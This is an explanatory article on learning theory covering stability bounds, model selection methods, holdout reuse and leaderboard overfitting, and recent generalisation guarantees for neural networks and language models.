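| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √((β + 1/n) ln(1/δ)) | 17 points | 5.5 points |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β ln n ln(n/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 114 points | 23 points |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | β ln n ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 29 points | 4.3 points |
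| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 4.7 points | 0.5 points |

The constants that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove are large enough to make the bound in the last row vacuous for 10,000 examples and about 28 points for a million.

The later proofs split the gap into two parts. The first part uses the average loss on each case over the rules the method would learn from all possible samples. This average doesn't depend on the actual sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it and gives the term √(ln(1/δ)/n). The second part comes from the difference between the learned rule's loss and this average. It is a sum of n terms, one for each example, that influence one another only weakly because the method is stable. Bousquet and colleagues bound this sum by repeatedly splitting the sample in half. Each of the log₂ n levels of splitting contributes a similar amount, which produces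 the factor ln n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the whole sum in one step, which avoids this factor.

Apart from constants, the bound in the last row of the table cannot be improved using only β and the range of the loss. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed stable methods whose gap is of order β + 1/√n with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extended this to small δ with a single learning problem that matches the bound for every δ down to e^(−cn), for some constant c. The method in that problem has a very large number of random features, none of them useful. It relies on a feature only if that feature leans strongly one way in the sample, and this reliance increases gradually enough to keep the method stable. In rare samples, a feature leans strongly by chance, and the learned rule then performs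 better on the sample than on new data.

Dewasurendra's learner is artificial, and an analysis that uses more facts about a particular method may give a better bound. One such fact is strong convexity, which means the loss curves upwards at some minimum rate λ in every direction. If the loss also has a limited slope, the expected excess risk of ERM is of order 1/(λn), regardless of the number of features. Markov's inequality turns this into a high-probability bound with a factor of 1/δ, which is 1,000 for δ = 0.001. Yegor Klochkov and Nikita Zhivotovskiy replaced 1/δ with ln n ln(1/δ) in 2021. *Algorithmic Stability I* removes the ln n, which leaves a factor of about 7 for the same δ at any sample size.

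## How are the bounds used to choose between models?

The bounds so far take the hypothesis class as given, but someone has to choose it. The newcomer could separate good papayas from bad ones with a straight line, a quadratic curve or a cubic curve in the plane of colour and softness. These classes have VC dimensions of 3, 6 and 10. A richer class may contain better rules, but its best rule is harder to find with the same number of papayas. Choosing the class with the lowest empirical risk doesn't work, because every line is also a quadratic curve, and so the richer class always fits the sample at least as well, even if its extra flexibility fits only noise.

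### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 solution, structural risk minimisation (SRM), applies the weighted union bound to whole classes instead of single rules. Before seeing the data, the learner lists the classes and gives class k a weight w_k. Applying uniform convergence to class k with failure probability δw_k then gives a margin ε_k. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the margins hold at once. SRM returns the rule with the lowest sum of empirical risk and margin, so the margin acts as a penalty on rich classes.

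The argument that limited ERM's excess risk to 2ε works here too, with this sum in place of the empirical risk. If ĥ is the rule that SRM returns and L*_k is the lowest risk in class k, it gives

L(ĥ) ≤ the smallest value of L*_k + 2ε_k over all classes k.

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality. An oracle that knew the distribution could identify the class with the best balance between a low L*_k and a small margin. SRM achieves nearly the guarantee that ERM would have in that class, without knowing the distribution. The only difference is that the class's weight enlarges the margin. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), choosing the second class on the list adds ln 6, about 1.8, to the ln(1/δ) in its margin.

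SRM can also handle classes that are too rich for PAC learning. The class of all polynomial curves has infinite VC dimension, but it is the union of a list of classes with finite dimension, one for each degree. The number of examples SRM needs then depends on the degree of the curve it is compared with, which the learner doesn't know. Sterkenburg stresses that the guarantee is relative to the learner's list and weights. A different list gives different margins, and the theory doesn't determine which list is right.

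A simple example uses the description-length penalty, which the weighted union bound justifies. Suppose model A takes 20 bits to describe and errs on 12% of the training sample, while model B takes 2,000 bits and errs on 2%. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalties are 2.9 and 26.4 percentage points. Adding these to the training errors gives bounds of 14.9% and 28.4%, so SRM chooses A. With a million examples and the same training errors, the bounds are 12.3% and 4.6%, so SRM chooses B. The choice switches from A to B at about 55,000 examples.

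With 10,000 examples, B's true risk could still be 5%. SRM chooses the model with the better guarantee, which isn't always the better model.

### Testing on a holdout set

The main alternative is to test every finished model on a holdout set and choose the one with the fewest errors, as in the procedure for amplifying confidence. The bound for finite classes then applies, with the number of candidates in place of |H|. With 20 candidates and 2,000 holdout examples, there is at least a 95% probability (δ = 0.05) that all 20 holdout estimates are within 4.1 percentage points of the true risks. In that case, the chosen model's risk is at most 8.2 points above the best candidate's.

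The complexity of the models doesn't affect this calculation. Suppose the newcomer trains models A and B on 8,000 papayas and tests them on the other 2,000. With two candidates, the margin is 3.3 percentage points, whether a model takes 20 bits to describe or 2,000. If A errs on 12% of the holdout papayas and B on 5%, A's true risk is at least 8.7% and B's is at most 8.3%, so B is the better model, although the description-length bound on 10,000 papayas favours A.

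Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, compare the holdout method with any other way of choosing among the same classes. If a fraction γ of the n examples is held out, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's risk is at most what the other method would achieve with (1 − γ)n examples, plus a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/(γn)). This is because the other method must also pick one of the trained candidates, so its risk can't be lower than that of the best candidate, and the holdout method's risk is close to that. The result holds for each individual problem, not only for the worst case.

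Holding out data leaves fewer examples for training, which occasionally matters a great deal. For example, a parity rule predicts "tasty" if an odd number of certain yes/no features are present. With 950 features and no knowledge of which ones count, the learner faces 2^950 possible rules, and each noiseless example rules out about half of those remaining. After 900 random examples, at least 2^50 rules still fit, and nearly all of them are no better than guessing. After 1,000 examples, almost certainly only the correct rule fits. Someone with 1,000 examples who holds out 100 therefore learns nothing useful. In most problems, error doesn't drop so suddenly.

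### Cross-validation, AIC and BIC

Cross-validation uses each example for both training and testing. In the five-fold version, the newcomer divides 10,000 papayas into five parts, trains each candidate on four of them, and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The newcomer then picks the candidate with the lowest average error and usually retrains it on all the data.

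The average error over the five parts is not equivalent to a test on 10,000 fresh papayas, because the five training sets overlap and the five trained rules differ. The holdout bound does apply to each part separately. For 20 candidates and five parts, the union bound covers 100 tests of 2,000 papayas each, and the margin is 4.6 percentage points. That is slightly worse than the 4.1 points for a single holdout set, and it applies to the average risk of the five rules, not the risk of the retrained one. Kearns and colleagues expect the lack of independence to do little harm on many problems, but they could not prove their theorem for the multi-fold version.

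The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) apply to models that give probabilities. Both start from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. For a model with p adjustable parameters, the user minimises

AIC = −2 ln(likelihood) + 2p, or BIC = −2 ln(likelihood) + p ln n.

Like SRM, AIC and BIC penalise complexity, but their justifications apply to large samples and include no failure probability δ. AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data. For large samples it is equivalent to cross-validation that leaves out one example at a time, as Mervyn Stone showed in 1977. BIC approximates a Bayesian calculation of which model is most probable. If the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it tends to 1 as the sample grows, under standard conditions.

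AIC doesn't have this property. However large the sample, it includes a single useless extra parameter about 16% of the time, while BIC includes one about 0.2% of the time for n = 10,000. But BIC is also more likely to leave out a useful parameter. If a parameter's true effect is twice the standard error of its estimate, including it improves predictions on average. At the same sample size, AIC includes it about 72% of the time and BIC about 15%.

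### Does minimising a bound pick good models?

Kearns and colleagues tested three methods on a problem where they could calculate each rule's true risk exactly. The inputs were random points on a line, and the true rule divided the line into 100 equal segments with alternating labels. They flipped 20% of the labels at random. Class d contained all rules with at most d changes of label, so its VC dimension was d, and a fast algorithm found the ERM rule in each class. They varied the sample size from 1 to 3,000 and averaged ten trials at each size.

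One method used a version of Vapnik's structural risk minimization (SRM) penalty. Another used the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which picks the rule with the shortest combined description of the rule and its errors. The third held out 10% of the examples.

No method was best at every sample size. MDL had the lowest error below about 1,000 examples. Between about 1,000 and 2,500, the SRM penalty did considerably better than MDL, and above that MDL, SRM and the holdout method performed similarly. The holdout method was never the best, but it was fairly close to the best throughout.

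With 500 examples, the SRM penalty selected about 40 label changes, far too few, and it needed about 1,500 examples to reach 100. MDL fitted the noise, selecting about 650 label changes with 2,000 examples. When Kearns and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, MDL was still fitting the noise with 15,000 examples. Halving the SRM penalty helped on small samples but led to overfitting on larger ones.

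Kearns and colleagues also proved that this problem affects every method that scores a class using only its training error and the ratio d/n. For any sample size, they constructed two learning tasks. In one, the simplest class is best and richer classes fit only noise. In the other, the correct rule is a parity rule, and only a class with d = n/2 contains it. Every such method has an error well above the best possible on at least one of the two tasks, while the holdout method does well on both. The proof relies on parity rules, which they concede may be atypical.

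### When a loose bound still ranks models correctly

A bound can be far from the true risk and still rank models correctly, for example if it overstates every model's risk by 30 percentage points. If all the models have the same VC dimension, their penalties are equal, so choosing the lowest bound means choosing the model with the lowest training error.

The ranking can be wrong when the bound overstates the risk of complex models more than that of simple ones. Suppose that models A and B have generalisation gaps half as large as their description-length penalties. B then becomes the better model at about 14,000 examples, but its bound doesn't fall below A's until 55,000. Just before that point, choosing the model with the lower bound still selects A, with a risk of 12.6%, instead of B, with a risk of 7.6%. In general, a penalty that is too large by a factor of c delays the switch to the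 complex model until the sample is c² times the size at which that model becomes better.

Kearns and colleagues left a logarithmic factor out of Vapnik's penalty because they found the penalty "uncompetitive" with it included. For 100 label changes and 2,000 examples, the full penalty is about 55 percentage points. A rule that gives every input the same label has an error of 50% and almost no penalty, so its full bound is lower than that of any rule with 100 segments. Without the logarithm, the penalty is about 16 points, and minimizing error plus penalty easily selects the correct number of segments. The simplified formula is no longer a proven bound, but it leads to better choices of model.

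Practitioners often go a step further and let the data set the size of the penalty. An example is the penalty on squared coefficients that makes a learner more stable. Its use is called regularisation, and Bousquet and colleagues note that its strength λ is usually hard to choose and that most people choose it with extra validation data. The theory then supplies the form of the penalty, and a holdout set supplies its strength. (Whether a vacuous bound can still rank neural networks is a separate empirical question.)

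### What goes wrong when a holdout set is reused

The holdout bound holds only if the candidate models don't depend on the holdout examples. This condition fails once someone designs a new model in response to the holdout results.

For example, suppose the labels of 2,000 holdout papayas are coin tosses, so no rule can be right more than half the time on new papayas. An analyst submits 500 rules that guess at random and learns each one's holdout score. The analyst then reverses the predictions of every rule that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 500. After the reversals, the rules average about 50.9% accuracy on the holdout papayas. The vote is right on about 65% of them, although its true accuracy is 50%. That gap of about 15 points is larger than the 5.0-point margin that would apply to 501 rules fixed in advance.

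The correct calculation must count every vote the analyst could have ended up with. The 500 answers of "above" or "below" 50% allow up to 2^500 possible votes, which makes the margin about 30 points. Feedback from a holdout set therefore widens the margin much as a longer description increases a penalty. Twenty yes/no answers multiply the failure probability by at most 2^20, about a million, and a holdout set of 10,000 is easily large enough to keep the margin small despite that increase.

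In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that an ordinary-looking analysis can cause the same problem. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 noise features and a random label. The analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets but 50% accurate on fresh data.

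Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each model the analyst submits:

1. Thresholdout compares the model's average score on the training set with its average score on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted.
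3. Otherwise it returns the holdout score plus random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, so changing one holdout example barely changes the probability of any answer, and the answers can reveal little about the particular sample. To keep all answers accurate to within τ, the size of the holdout set has to grow like 1/τ², with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the budget. The analyst can therefore ask very many questions, as long as few of the models overfit. In the experiment with noise features, Thresholdout's reported accuracy was correct to within its tolerance of 4 points.

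Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a simpler mechanism for public leaderboards, the Ladder, which announces a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best, so participants learn almost nothing about the test set from most submissions. For a fixed accuracy, the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it would if all the models had been chosen in advance.

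### What happened to public test sets

Machine learning researchers have reused some public test sets for years without any such protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked the consequences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled photographs. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling images to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and tested existing models on them.

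Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Newer models lost the least, even though researchers had had more opportunity to tune them to the old test images, which suggests that reuse didn't cause the drop. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images in the new sets. The evidence is indirect, because they couldn't draw new images from exactly the original distribution.

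Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided that difficulty by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores contestants can see throughout the competition, and a private part that determines the final ranking. Even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions, the public scores were rarely misleading, and any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had clearly larger gaps between public and private scores. One of these hadn't split its data properly, and the others had very small test sets or data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

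Several explanations have been offered for why reuse did so little harm. One is that researchers who respond only to convincing improvements over the best model are, in effect, using the Ladder. Another, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that the models are similar. Testing two models that make nearly the same errors uses up little more of the test set than testing one, for the same reason that the union bound overcounts copies of a rule.

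Later work supports the finding for ordinary tuning. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each type of model, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and selected the best either on a validation set or directly on the test set. Selecting on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data were split. The ranking of the models stayed essentially the same as long as all were tuned the same way, but it is still unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on a validation set.

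The reassuring results mostly concern leaderboards with a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study benchmarks with several criteria, which users can weight as they like. Many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each one reveals something about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions k. But if the number of criteria grows like ln k, the required size is of order √k.

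They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They submitted thousands of random "routers", which send each prompt to one of two language models, and combined them by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the final router ranked first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials, on average over the four benchmarks. When it showed the separate task scores of every router that no earlier submission dominated, this happened in 95% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and nobody knows how often ordinary model development has a similar effect.

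## Do the bounds say anything about large neural networks?

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on the sample. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, and the classical bounds then give margins above 100 percentage points. Yet such networks usually predict well on new data.

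### Networks that fit random labels

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten categories, and replaced every label with one chosen at random. A standard image network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only about 10% on test photographs, which is chance. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly and reached about 86% on the test photographs. The usual safeguards against overfitting raised test accuracy only to 89%, so they can't be the main reason the network did well on new photographs. On ImageNet, a network fitted more than 95% of the random labels of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

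A bound that depends only on the class, the sample size and the training error can't be useful here, because the two CIFAR-10 networks share all three, yet the gap between training and test error is 14 points for one and 90 for the other. A bound on the gap that holds for every distribution has to cover the second network, so it can't be smaller than 90 points for the first. If the class can fit random yes/no labels perfectly, the Rademacher bound is vacuous too.

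### Where uniform convergence fails

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that the margin can be vacuous even when it covers only the rules that training returns from typical samples of the actual distribution. This smaller class leaves out the rules that memorise random labels, unless the actual labels are random.

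In a simplified version of their example, the learner has 1,000 cases with yes/no labels. Each case has one informative feature, which always agrees with the label, and 1.6 million noise features. For each feature, the learner adds up the values in the "yes" cases, subtracts those in the "no" cases, and uses the total as the weight. The score of a case is the weighted sum of its features, with the sign chosen so that a positive score means a correct prediction. We can scale the features so that the informative one adds 1 to every score. On a training case, the noise adds 8, because the weights include that case's own noise. On a new case, the noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, so the true risk, which is the probability of a negative score, is below one in a million.

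Reversing the sign of every noise feature in the sample, and nothing else, produces a sample that is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the rule learned from the original sample gives each reversed case a score of about 1 − 8 = −7 and misclassifies all of them. If more than half of all samples count as typical, some typical sample has a reversed version that is also typical. The rule learned from that sample has a true risk near zero but an empirical risk of 100% on the reversed version, so a margin that covers all typical rules and samples must be almost 100 percentage points.

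Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a neural network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. They also found that several published bounds based on the size of the weights grew with the training set, even though the test error fell.

Later authors accepted the example and looked for a weaker requirement than uniform convergence. The rule in the example does worse on the reversed sample than on new data, but a risk bound only has to rule out doing much worse on new data than on the sample. Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro (2020) studied a noisy regression problem where ordinary uniform convergence also fails, and showed that a bound restricted to rules with zero training error can still explain why learning succeeds. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2020) compared the learned rule with a randomised stand-in for which uniform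 convergence holds. In the example, the stand-in could keep the informative weight and replace the memorised noise with fresh noise, which hardly changes the true risk.

### Measures that track the gap

A quantity can be useless as a bound and still predict which networks generalise well. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). They trained more than 10,000 image networks with different settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and checked how well more than 40 measures ranked the networks by generalisation gap. Measures of sharpness, which reflect how little the weights can change before the training error rises, were among the best. Many measures based on the size of the weights did poorly, and some ranked the networks in the wrong order.

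These conclusions have not held up well. Dziugaite and colleagues argued later in 2020 that averaging over many settings hides failures, and found no measure that predicted the gap reliably under every change of settings. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that sharpness correlates poorly with generalisation in modern networks, and that sharper solutions sometimes do better on data from a different distribution.

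One weakness of such measures is that they depend on how a network's weights represent its rule. For example, in a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the size of the weights but not the predictions. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, point out that such rescaling can make the PAC-Bayes divergence arbitrarily large. In their experiments, searching for the most favourable rescaling typically cut the divergence to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

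Bounds based on weight size can be far too large to be useful. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed one such upper bound of about 4 × 10²¹ percent on the error of a CIFAR-10 network whose test error was 5.8%.

### Paying for bits

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first informative bounds for networks with many more weights than examples. They trained a network with about 470,000 weights on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then applied a PAC-Bayes bound, which grows as the learner's final distribution over rules (the posterior) moves further from one chosen in advance (the prior). The prior was a bell curve around each random starting weight. The posterior was a bell curve around each trained weight, and they adjusted its centres and widths to make the bound as small as possible.

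The resulting randomised network misclassified 2.8% of training images and 3.4% of test images. The divergence was about 5,100, which gives a bound of 16.1% using the sharper form based on kl(q,p), or about 24% using the square-root form. With random labels, the divergence rose to about 200,000 and the bound to 135%. Unlike a bound for the whole class, this one distinguishes the network that learned from the one that memorised.

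Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) got bounds for larger image networks by compressing a single network, using the description-length weights that the union bound allows. The same recipe underlies most later results:

1. Before seeing the sample, fix a starting network and a decoder, which turns a string of bits into a change to that network.
2. Train with any method, but express the final change with few adjustable numbers.
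3. Round those numbers to a few levels and compress them.
4. Count the bits, including those that record any choice made after looking at the data, and add the corresponding margin to the training error.

A margin of 10 points allows about one bit for every 35 examples. At one bit per weight, a billion weights would require 35 billion examples, so the change must be tiny compared with the network.

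Lotfi and colleagues certified error rates of at most 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. The bounds fell to 16.6% and 40.9% when they first trained on part of the data and then counted only the complexity of the change learned from the rest. In 2024 they extended the method to a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and bounded its average loss at 12.1 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.6 bits. A loss of 12.1 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 4,400 equally likely tokens, so the guarantee is informative but weak.

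*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the count of weights with a count of active features, about 24,000 for GPT-2 Small and 16,000 for Gemma-2B. For GPT-2 Small, the resulting bound is 14.8 bits, compared with a measured loss of 7.4 bits and 15.6 bits for uniform guessing. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.6 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.4 bits and 18.0 bits for uniform guessing. With a calibration set of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.1 bits, which is worse than guessing.

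### Billion-parameter models after reinforcement learning

The recipe gives much tighter bounds when the starting network is already capable and training only has to adapt it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies the recipe to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes correct answers more likely.

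The bound penalizes only the complexity of the final model, so the search for that model can be as elaborate as the learner likes. Zhu and colleagues trained a "teacher" with a large number of adjustable values. They then trained a "student" to match the teacher's token probabilities, allowing it to change only 16 numbers in each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in total. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five levels. Because they had tried ten possible numbers of levels, they added four bits to record which one they chose. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy.

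The model's answers are random, so its accuracy on a single task is an average over possible answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore treated the randomness as noise drawn in advance. The model, task and noise together then determine the answer, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the random draws of both tasks and noise. The researchers estimated the training accuracy from 4,096 tasks with 64 answers each. With δ = 0.05, their formula gives the following margins.

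| Domain | Training tasks | Bits in the change | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The certified accuracy is therefore 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. It is 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the bound shows that training improved accuracy on new tasks of the same kind. Training the small set of numbers without a teacher lowered the certified accuracy by 15% on average. An ordinary LoRA adapter, which tunes a model through small added matrices, needs so many bits that the bound was vacuous even at the smallest size tested.

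### Judges, prompts and comparisons

The bit count can be even smaller. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bounded the error of language models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. They adapted models already built for this task to new sets of labelled examples. In the most compact version, the change to an eight-billion-weight judge consists of one two-bit number per layer and one scale shared by all layers. For a judge with 32 layers, that is 80 bits before small overheads.

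The next table shows the results for Qwen3Guard 8B, one of the five judges, with δ = 0.05. The last column gives the test error of the same judge after ordinary LoRA tuning, for which the bound was 100% on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Examples | Bound, compact change | Test error, compact change | Test error, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
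| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

With 300,567 examples, the bound is within one percentage point of the test error. The benefit of more compression depends on the sample size. Rounding to two bits usually gave the tightest bound on the two small benchmarks, but four bits gave tighter bounds on average on the two large ones, where the extra errors from coarse rounding loosened the bound more than the saved bits tightened it.

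A user can also adapt a model by rewriting its instructions, or prompt, and then the bound's complexity penalty applies only to the prompt. Victor Akinwande and colleagues (2023) weighted each prompt by the probability that a language model assigns to its text. On large datasets, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, adapted the idea to small datasets by giving the language model a sentence that describes the task, which makes sensible prompts more probable.

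They tested this on classifying online comments as hate speech. Minimising the bound led to the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. Maximising training accuracy alone led to a much longer prompt that lists race, religion and other characteristics. Its training error was lower (8.7% instead of 13.1%), but its test error was 14.1% and its bound was 163%. Penalising complexity produced the better prompt here, though this is one small experiment.

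*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of bits the model receives from the data during training. Its method randomly changes a pretrained model, compares versions on the whole dataset, and passes on only which version did better. As with yes/no answers from a holdout set, 300 comparisons allow at most 2^300 final models, however many weights the method changed. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 10 percentage points.

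### Certifying the original network

These bounds all apply to a restricted or compressed network. Bazinet and colleagues instead bound the error of an unmodified network using a simpler surrogate. Whenever the original network errs and the surrogate doesn't, the two disagree. The original's risk is therefore at most the surrogate's risk plus the rate at which they disagree, and estimating that rate requires only fresh, unlabeled inputs.

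The surrogate for the CIFAR-10 network, which had a test error of 5.8%, was trained on half of the training data and then modified by a compressed change of about 30 bytes. The bound on the surrogate's error was 20.2%, and allowing for disagreement raised it to 35.1% for the original network. A PAC-Bayes surrogate gave 28.1%. On MNIST, where the original's test error was 0.5%, the two kinds of surrogate gave 3.5% and 4.8%. The method also gave informative bounds, below the maximum possible loss of 0.18, for two language models that classified product reviews. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, which had a test loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, which had a test loss of 0.010.

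The tightest bounds, 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 1.8% for MNIST, were holdout bounds, obtained by training a surrogate on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest.

### Certificate or explanation?

A holdout test is usually a better way to certify a model. Zhu and colleagues could set aside 4,096 of their 456,285 mathematics tasks, less than 1%, and test any finished model on them with a margin of about 1.9 percentage points instead of 10.9. They could also certify the more accurate teacher without compressing it. Bazinet and colleagues kept about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. Testing the original network directly on those images, using their labels, would bound its error at about 7.4%.

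Training-data bounds compare best with holdout bounds when labels are scarce. Lamb and colleagues found that their bounds were tighter than holdout bounds, by as much as 27 points on Egida, when the holdout set was very small. But holdout bounds became tighter once they used about 10% of the data on the two small benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within three points of each other.

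Lamb and colleagues reply that a holdout bound can't explain why a model learned, because it doesn't depend on the model's complexity, whereas a bound computed from the training data can. If a change of 7,726 bits fits hundreds of thousands of mathematics tasks well, it can't have memorised them one by one, and the union bound turns this into a proof that most of its accuracy will carry over to new tasks. Dziugaite and Roy's result for random labels supports this view, since their bound becomes vacuous exactly when the network has nothing to learn.

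How much this explains depends on the model. In the judge experiments, the bound tightens as descriptions get shorter partly because the formula includes their length, but the test errors follow a different pattern. Ordinary LoRA takes 0.8 to 28 million bits on BeaverTails and has a vacuous bound, yet it makes fewer errors on new cases than the compact change on every benchmark in the table. Either something else explains its success, or it has a short description that nobody has found. When Lamb and colleagues chose among compact versions of one judge, choosing by the bound gave a higher average test error (21.7%) than choosing by a holdout set (20.9%).

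Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, look for a measure of complexity that applies to ordinary training. They train a network on larger and larger parts of the training data and add up its loss on each new block before training on it. They then subtract the final network's loss on all the data. The difference, which they call prequential regret, had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They prove that, for networks that fit the data almost perfectly, its expected value limits the description length of the trained weights. The measure needs no separate test set, but each new block is in effect a small holdout set for the network trained on the earlier blocks, which makes the strong correlation less surprising.

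Some authors now value a bound because its separate terms show where error comes from. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) offers a certificate that separates several sources of error in a simplified description of a network, but does not claim that it is the tightest available bound on risk.

The tightest bounds for language models also don't count the information in the pretrained network, because they treat the network as part of the decoder. This is valid only if the network doesn't depend on the sample, and Lamb and colleagues note that they know of no overlap between their benchmarks and the judges' pretraining data. Under that condition, such a bound explains why a small adjustment to a capable model generalises, but not how the model became capable. Lotfi and colleagues did bound pretraining itself, but their bound of 12.1 bits per token is much looser.

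## What does the guarantee assume, and what survives when an assumption fails?

Anyone who relies on a PAC bound accepts five assumptions:

- Every case, past or future, comes from one fixed distribution.
- The draws are independent of one another.
- The learner fixed the hypothesis class, or the prior, before seeing the data.
- The losses have an upper limit, or at least a finite variance.
- Somebody can run the learner in a reasonable time.

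The i.i.d. assumption requires samples to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. When it fails, a guarantee is often still possible in a different form. Reusing a holdout set violates the requirement to fix the hypothesis class in advance. Estimators such as the median-of-means can handle unbounded losses.

### Are real data i.i.d.?

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni's *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) presented Vapnik's theory to philosophers as one response to the problem of induction. In *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), Shafer doubted that many applications satisfy the i.i.d. assumption.

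Doubt that past frequencies will hold in the future is as old as the law of large numbers. In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz about pairs of one young and one old person. If the young person outlived the old one in 1,000 pairs and died first in 500, Bernoulli would conclude that the first outcome is twice as probable. Leibniz answered that new diseases appear, so no number of past deaths can limit what happens later. Shafer sees the next three centuries of probability theory as a continuation of this debate. By 1960 the statistician Jerzy Neyman described science as the study of processes whose probabilities change over time.

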